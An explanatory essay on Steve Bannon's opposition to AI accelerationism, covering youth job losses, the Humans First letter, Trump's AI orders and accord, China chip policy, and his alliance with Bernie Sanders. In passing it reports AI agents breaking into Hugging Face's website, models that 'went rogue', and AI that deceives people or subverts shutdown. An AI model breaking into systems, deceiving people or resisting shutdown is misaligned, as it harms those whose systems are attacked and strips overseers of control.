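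Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI tools for children's online safety, told Mitchell that the three groups opposed to the accelerationists make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. His figure is a guess, and he has a stake in the issue. Counting the three groups together also overstates how united they are. A parent who wants age checks on chatbots may not object to a company building AGI. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wants technology companies to be accountable but warned that too much regulation would mean losing to China. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies mainly wanted families and religious groups to have a voice in the White House's deliberations. Bannon can count on these allies to oppose Sacks, but they may not support the policy he wants instead.

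### Who loses work, and when

Bannon expects the first job losses among people in their twenties in entry-level office jobs. He told Mitchell that people get into a profession in those years, and that AI is already "blocking that in administrative, managerial, and lower level tech" work. Joe Allen, Bannon's own expert on the subject, told Mitchell for the same article that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs but might cause drastic losses if it kept improving.

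Bannon is mostly describing young people, many of them university-educated office workers, rather than the factory workers his movement claims to speak for. Polling cited by Mitchell showed that Trump's approval among Generation Z, the youngest voters, had fallen 42 points in a year, and Bannon believes fear of losing jobs to AI is "a major reason". He offered no evidence for that, and young people had many other reasons to turn against Trump that year. In Bannon's argument, working-class voters would be affected later, if AI-driven robots take over manual jobs. Axios wrote that "the data backs Bannon's fear" because manufacturing was losing jobs while AI boomed, but it blamed those losses on Trump's tariffs.

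The White House replies that AI will make each worker more productive rather than replace them. It also expects new jobs in manufacturing, construction and energy as companies build data centres. Kevin Hassett, who directs Trump's National Economic Council, said AI assistants would help productive workers make "a heck of a lot of money".

Research published in 2026 partly supports both sides. At Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, which is closer to the White House's view of the workforce as a whole. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, similarly found that since late 2022 French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, with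 no discernible fall in total headcount.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy usually hits new entrants first, so it could account for part of the apparent effect of AI in the other two results.

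On this evidence, Bannon is probably right about who is hurt first and wrong about the scale so far. The White House's answer does not address his point, because AI can augment experienced workers while young people lose out. If an analyst with an AI assistant can do the work of two juniors, the employer stops hiring juniors. Building data centres would help some young people, but few of those who trained for office jobs. All three studies cover a period when AI was weaker than it is now, so even the Canadian result does not show what will happen by 2028.

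### The Humans First letter

Bannon's most concrete demand, that Trump test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, does little about jobs. He and more than 60 other Trump supporters, including the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, made the demand in an open letter to the president in May 2026. Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve humans and not replace them, organised the letter. "The letter lays out [that] we must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon told Axios.

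The signatories argued that AI systems which can now, or could soon, help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets deserve "the same seriousness and care" as nuclear systems and aviation. In both industries, the government acts before the public faces the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of aircraft before an American airline can carry passengers in it, and a company needs a federal licence to run a reactor.

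The comparison works well as an argument about who should carry the burden of proof, but less well as a plan, because AI has nothing like the detailed standards that aviation engineers have built up over decades of accidents and that inspectors use to test designs. A rule that applies at release also comes late for Bannon's deepest fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave AI's growing ability to improve itself as a main reason for slowing down, and a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing either. A test for bioweapons also would not stop a safe model from replacing junior clerks.

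Republican voters seem to support government testing of AI. In a Future of Life Institute poll reported by Kahn, 79 percent of them wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and people readily agree to safety tests when a pollster doesn't mention the drawbacks. Still, wording alone would be unlikely to produce majorities that large.

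### How the White House responded

No official reply to the letter is on record, but Trump's actions that week amounted to a refusal. He was due to sign a much milder order on May 21. The draft would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump called off the ceremony while some of the invited executives were on their way to Washington.

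Sacks had left his post two months earlier, but he still attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then phoned Trump to object. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to the president. Semafor reported that they succeeded partly because accelerationist officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were receptive. According to Politico, as cited by Kahn, Sacks argued that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Bannon would presumably agree with both predictions but see them as reasons to support the order.

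The episode supports Bannon's claims about the industry's access to Trump, but it undermines the idea that advisers are misleading a president who would otherwise side with Bannon. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want "to do anything to get in the way of that lead". In September, long after Sacks had left office, Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence "a hoax".

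Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. It kept the review voluntary and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The text also rules out using that section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*. The Humans First signatories had asked for almost exactly that kind of requirement. The law firm King & Spalding noted a post in which the White House denied overseeing AI models because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

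Some officials had been closer to Bannon's position. Shortly before the letter, Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media. Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing, with the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury all claiming a role.

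In September 2026 Bannon said he wanted Trump to act by executive order because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). He is right that Congress is slow, but this route makes his demand harder to meet, because a president can't impose a new licensing system on private companies without a law that gives him the power. Without one, Trump could make requests like the Mythos request, which Anthropic complied with but, as Transformer observed, could in theory have refused. A mandatory approval system would almost certainly have to go through Congress.

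### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to a Newsweek report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members,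 according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The promises were given deadlines on December 3. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

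| | Humans First letter | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who checks? | The government | The government, for up to 30 days before release | Company safety teams and auditors the companies hire |
| Can the government block a release? | Yes | No | No |

The accord gives Bannon outside scrutiny but not the binding rules he asked for. AI companies hire their own auditors under the accord, as companies do in finance, but the law requires financial audits and punishes false ones. An AI company that dislikes its auditor's findings can release the model anyway and, at worst, displease the president. That is a real deterrent because these companies do so much business with the government, but it depends on the president's mood.

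The accord still went further than the White House had been willing to go in June. The events of September explain this better than the letter does. Amodei had just published an essay promising to rein in Anthropic's most advanced work. He cited, among other things, a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the website of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay. By then the companies were asking for some form of restraint, and a voluntary accord let Trump agree to this without a new law.

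### China and the case against restraint

Trump's usual reason for refusing regulation is the race with China. Bessent said in the spring that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was open to some guardrails but said of a moratorium on developing AI, "We will lose the race." Accelerationists raise the serious objection that American law binds only American companies. If those companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the world gets the same dangerous technology a little later, from a government Bannon regards as an enemy.

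Bannon does not accept competition with China as a reason to deregulate, though he is more hostile to China than most people who make that argument. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that at a Washington conference on September 15 he called on the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology". In January he had accused the broligarchs of telling the White House and Congress that selling China the entire AI ecosystem carried no risk.

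This exposes an inconsistency in the policy he attacks. The administration thinks losing the AI race to China would be fatal, yet it has been willing to let Nvidia sell advanced chips there. Defenders of the sales, including Sacks, argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Huang, whose company sells the chips, argues that restrictions have not slowed Chinese AI. The evidence is mixed. Transformer reported in the spring that Chinese companies were turning to a new Huawei AI chip, which supports Huang, but also that Huawei was struggling to make enough of them, which suggests that a chip shortage does hold China back. Republicans in Congress have proposed their own limits. Senator Jim Banks's bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips, one of Nvidia's most advanced lines, and Josh Hawley's would prohibit all trade in AI technology with China.

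A cutoff would address part of the accelerationists' objection. If it slowed Chinese companies by six months, American companies could use some of that time for testing and keep their lead. But it would not stop China from making its own chips, hiring its own researchers or training models on American models' answers, which requires no smuggled hardware. A cutoff would also take time to enforce, and Bannon told the conference that the quarantine should come before domestic regulation. Taken literally, that would delay the testing he had demanded in May.

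The objection that restraint would help China catch up is much stronger against stopping AGI altogether, which is where Bannon's religious argument leads, than against a 30- or 90-day review. A review delays a model's release, but its developers can keep working on the next one in the meantime, so it would reduce the American lead only modestly, even if China kept its access to American technology. Cutting off that access might delay a Chinese AGI by years but could not prevent it. Only an agreement that also bound China, such as the treaty Bernie Sanders proposes, would address that.

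## The Statement on Superintelligence and the left-right coalition

Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence seven months before he asked Trump to have the government test AI models. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the statement on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

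How much the proposed prohibition would forbid depends on how superintelligence is defined. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold, requiring AI to outperform all humans on only "most" such tasks. (The institute's website now dates the release March 27, 2026, but the institute issued it with the statement.) This difference is tolerable in an open letter but would not be in a regulation, because a company might pass the lower threshold well before the higher one.

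Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed the statement at its launch. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatories from the American right included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Dastin's Reuters article *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* described Bannon's support as a sign of "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right".

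The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone could sign online, so these totals are weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll.

### What the public thinks

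The institute released its own poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Sixty-four percent did not want anyone to develop "superhuman AI" under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute donates to its publisher, splits that figure into 30 percent who said no one should ever develop it and 34 percent who said development should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

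Respondents first read a description of the technology, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reprints. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but also said that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The poll therefore measured opinions after a short briefing.

Opposition was strongest among respondents who scored highest on knowledge of what AI can do. In that group, 72 percent opposed development under current conditions, compared with 49 percent in the lowest-scoring group. The gap seems to count against the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance, though the test probably also picked out people who were already worried, since part of the score came from knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown.

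Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, and Tegmark counted everyone else as opposed, including people who were unsure. Bryson Gillette counted 16 percent as supporting development by adding those who would leave it to normal business processes. That is still a small minority, but Republicans, who belong to Bannon's own party, made up 47 percent of those who disagreed with him.

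### What Bannon's signature commits him to

Bannon does not seem to have explained at the time why he signed. The press release quotes many other signers but not him, and he did not immediately respond to Dastin's request for comment.

Signing the statement committed Bannon to very little in the short term. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reads the text as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. The essay also points out that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence for years, so on their own view the prohibition would affect hardly anyone until then.

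Bannon objects to AGI as well as superintelligence, but the Statement on Superintelligence he signed would let companies build AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that the prohibition should cover both, because a company with AGI could reach superintelligence just by adding hardware to make the system think faster or to run many copies. A reply in the same discussion said that too few people yet agreed on stopping AGI. Leaving AGI out was easier to defend in October 2025 than it is now. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

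The two conditions also fit badly with his religious argument, because neither scientists nor voters could authorise what he regards as usurping God. If the public is as keen on brain chips as he predicts, it might well accept superintelligence too. If scientists also agreed that it was safe, the statement would give Bannon no grounds for keeping the prohibition.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in Trump's White House, attacked the statement as counterproductive. He argued that only a global body with almost unchecked power could enforce it, and said he could not see how safety research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws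 are far easier to enforce.

Tegmark is right that a demand can come before a statute, but enforcement is still a problem, and a worse one for Bannon than for most signers. Unlike a ban on child labour, which protects a country's children whatever its neighbours do, a ban on superintelligence in one country leaves it exposed if another country builds it. Some signers would solve this with a treaty, while Bannon relies on his technology cutoff.

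### From New Orleans to the declaration

In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to agree on principles. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. She places the meeting early in the month, but the institute's copy of the resulting text gives the dates as January 26 to 28. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organisers. The institute chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs one of its programs, had noticed that company interests tended to take over such meetings. The institute had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and Altman and Musk both endorsed the resulting principles.

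Joe Allen attended, but the attendee list is private, so it is not known whether Bannon did. By the time the article appeared, Allen was a former *War Room* correspondent and a senior fellow at Humans First, the group behind the May letter to Trump. He was surprised by how quickly the attendees agreed. Even the least popular position had 94 percent approval, although this is less impressive because the institute had chosen the guests.

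The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed on March 4, and its individual endorsers include Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Several of the declaration's 33 principles resemble positions taken on *War Room*, including no AI monopolies, no government bailouts for AI companies, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. The clause on superintelligence repeats the October statement almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute's page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) later showed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

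The drafters reached agreement partly by leaving things out. The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to Bannon's fear of transhumanism, but none of the principles forbids brain implants or gene editing. Unions also got less than they wanted. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main American union federation, said it supported "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own list, which conservatives who signed the declaration did not have to endorse. That list begins with stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining.

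In February, the institute polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. This does not show that opposition had grown since October, because the earlier poll covered all adults and this one asked people to choose between opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026).

Bannon's demands became more modest over time. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. In March he endorsed the prohibition again through the declaration, which also called for "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems that people might be unable to control. In May the Humans First letter asked only for government approval before release, not before development. These demands don't contradict each other, because a government could adopt all of them at once. The likely reason for the change is that an open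 letter carries little risk for its signers, while the May letter had to ask for something a president who dislikes regulation might conceivably accept. None of the three documents would stop companies from building ordinary AI, and Bannon's wish to keep American AI away from China makes sense only if he thinks it is worth having.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

By the spring of 2026, journalists had begun to talk of a "Bernie-to-Bannon" coalition. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, had come to the issue separately from Bannon. In March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress regulated AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reported that he hoped this would slow the technology's advance. Bannon also opposes the data centres. In August, after several companies reported that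 their models had gone rogue, Sanders wrote to AI chief executives asking them to pause development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a ban much wider than the one in the statement Bannon signed. It would cover systems that surpass human intelligence and also systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which a model well short of superintelligence could do.

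The two men appeared one after the other on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute held at a Washington hotel. Several hundred people attended, according to a New York Times report cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders told them that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Trump's ignorance of the subject was "truly embarrassing". Bannon then praised Sanders for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk", adding that they obviously had different opinions of the president. They agreed about the power of the industry's billionaires but agreed much less about what to do.

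| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Other advanced AI | Pause until a new federal agency has rules | Government testing and approval before release |
| China | Treaty with Xi Jinping to pause development | No American chips or AI technology for China |
| Route | Act of Congress | Executive action by Trump |

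Sanders and Bannon are closer on China than they sounded on stage. The Sanders-Casar bill lists export controls as one tool for preventing superintelligence abroad, so Sanders would also restrict some sales. He would use the restrictions to support an agreement, while Bannon wants a total cutoff for its own sake. Such a cutoff might push Beijing to negotiate, or it might convince Xi that a pause was a trick to keep China behind.

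Neither man can get what he wants by his preferred route alone. Bannon would almost certainly need Congress. Sanders's ban needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes even in a Democratic Congress. Bannon could help Sanders because he has access to Trump and influence over Republican primary voters. But Trump had rejected such fears the day before the assembly, and the senator who moved towards Sanders's position that week was a Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

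### Objections to the alliance

The harshest attack came from the far left, in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), which accused Sanders and the union leaders who spoke there of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". Amy Kremer of Humans First also spoke. Her previous group organised the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, before the attack on the Capitol. The site is Trotskyist and opposes the Democrats anyway, so it is a poor guide to what Sanders's supporters think. Still, a shared platform does introduce Bannon to people who would otherwise avoid him, and he campaigns for much besides AI rules.

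The same article criticises the institute's funding. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and sat on its board, and Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it some $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Speakers were denouncing oligarchs at an event whose organiser got much of its money from them. This is more awkward for Bannon than for Sanders, because Musk is the oligarch he attacks most. The donations do not show that the donors set the institute's agenda, and it now campaigns against the kind of AI that Musk's company is trying to build.

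Axios notes that some critics see doom-laden warnings about superintelligence as another form of hype for the industry and a distraction from the harm AI does now. The declaration partly addresses this objection, since many of its principles cover matters such as companies' liability for damage and chatbots that exploit children.

Supporters of the alliance mostly answer that the issue matters more than party loyalty. Allen compared it to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their politics. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave Nguyen a more practical reason. She said her union could put only so much pressure on legislators by itself, but legislators would be nervous if other unions, churches and conservatives joined it.

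The coalition also needs many supporters because its opponents have more money. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states, and as a charity it cannot endorse candidates. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund, spent roughly the same amount trying to defeat one congressional candidate, Alex Bores of New York, according to a Politico report cited in Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Casar told Politico that consultants were advising politicians to avoid the subject for fear of such spending.

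It is doubtful whether the alliance can agree on legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted in the spring that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble, and Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, called the two men's proposals "far apart". The assembly did launch a coalition of more than 50 organisations, which plans to work on the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. The states are a sensible place to start because they can regulate chatbots and data centres, on which the members largely agree. However, they cannot make treaties with China or cut off its supply of chips.
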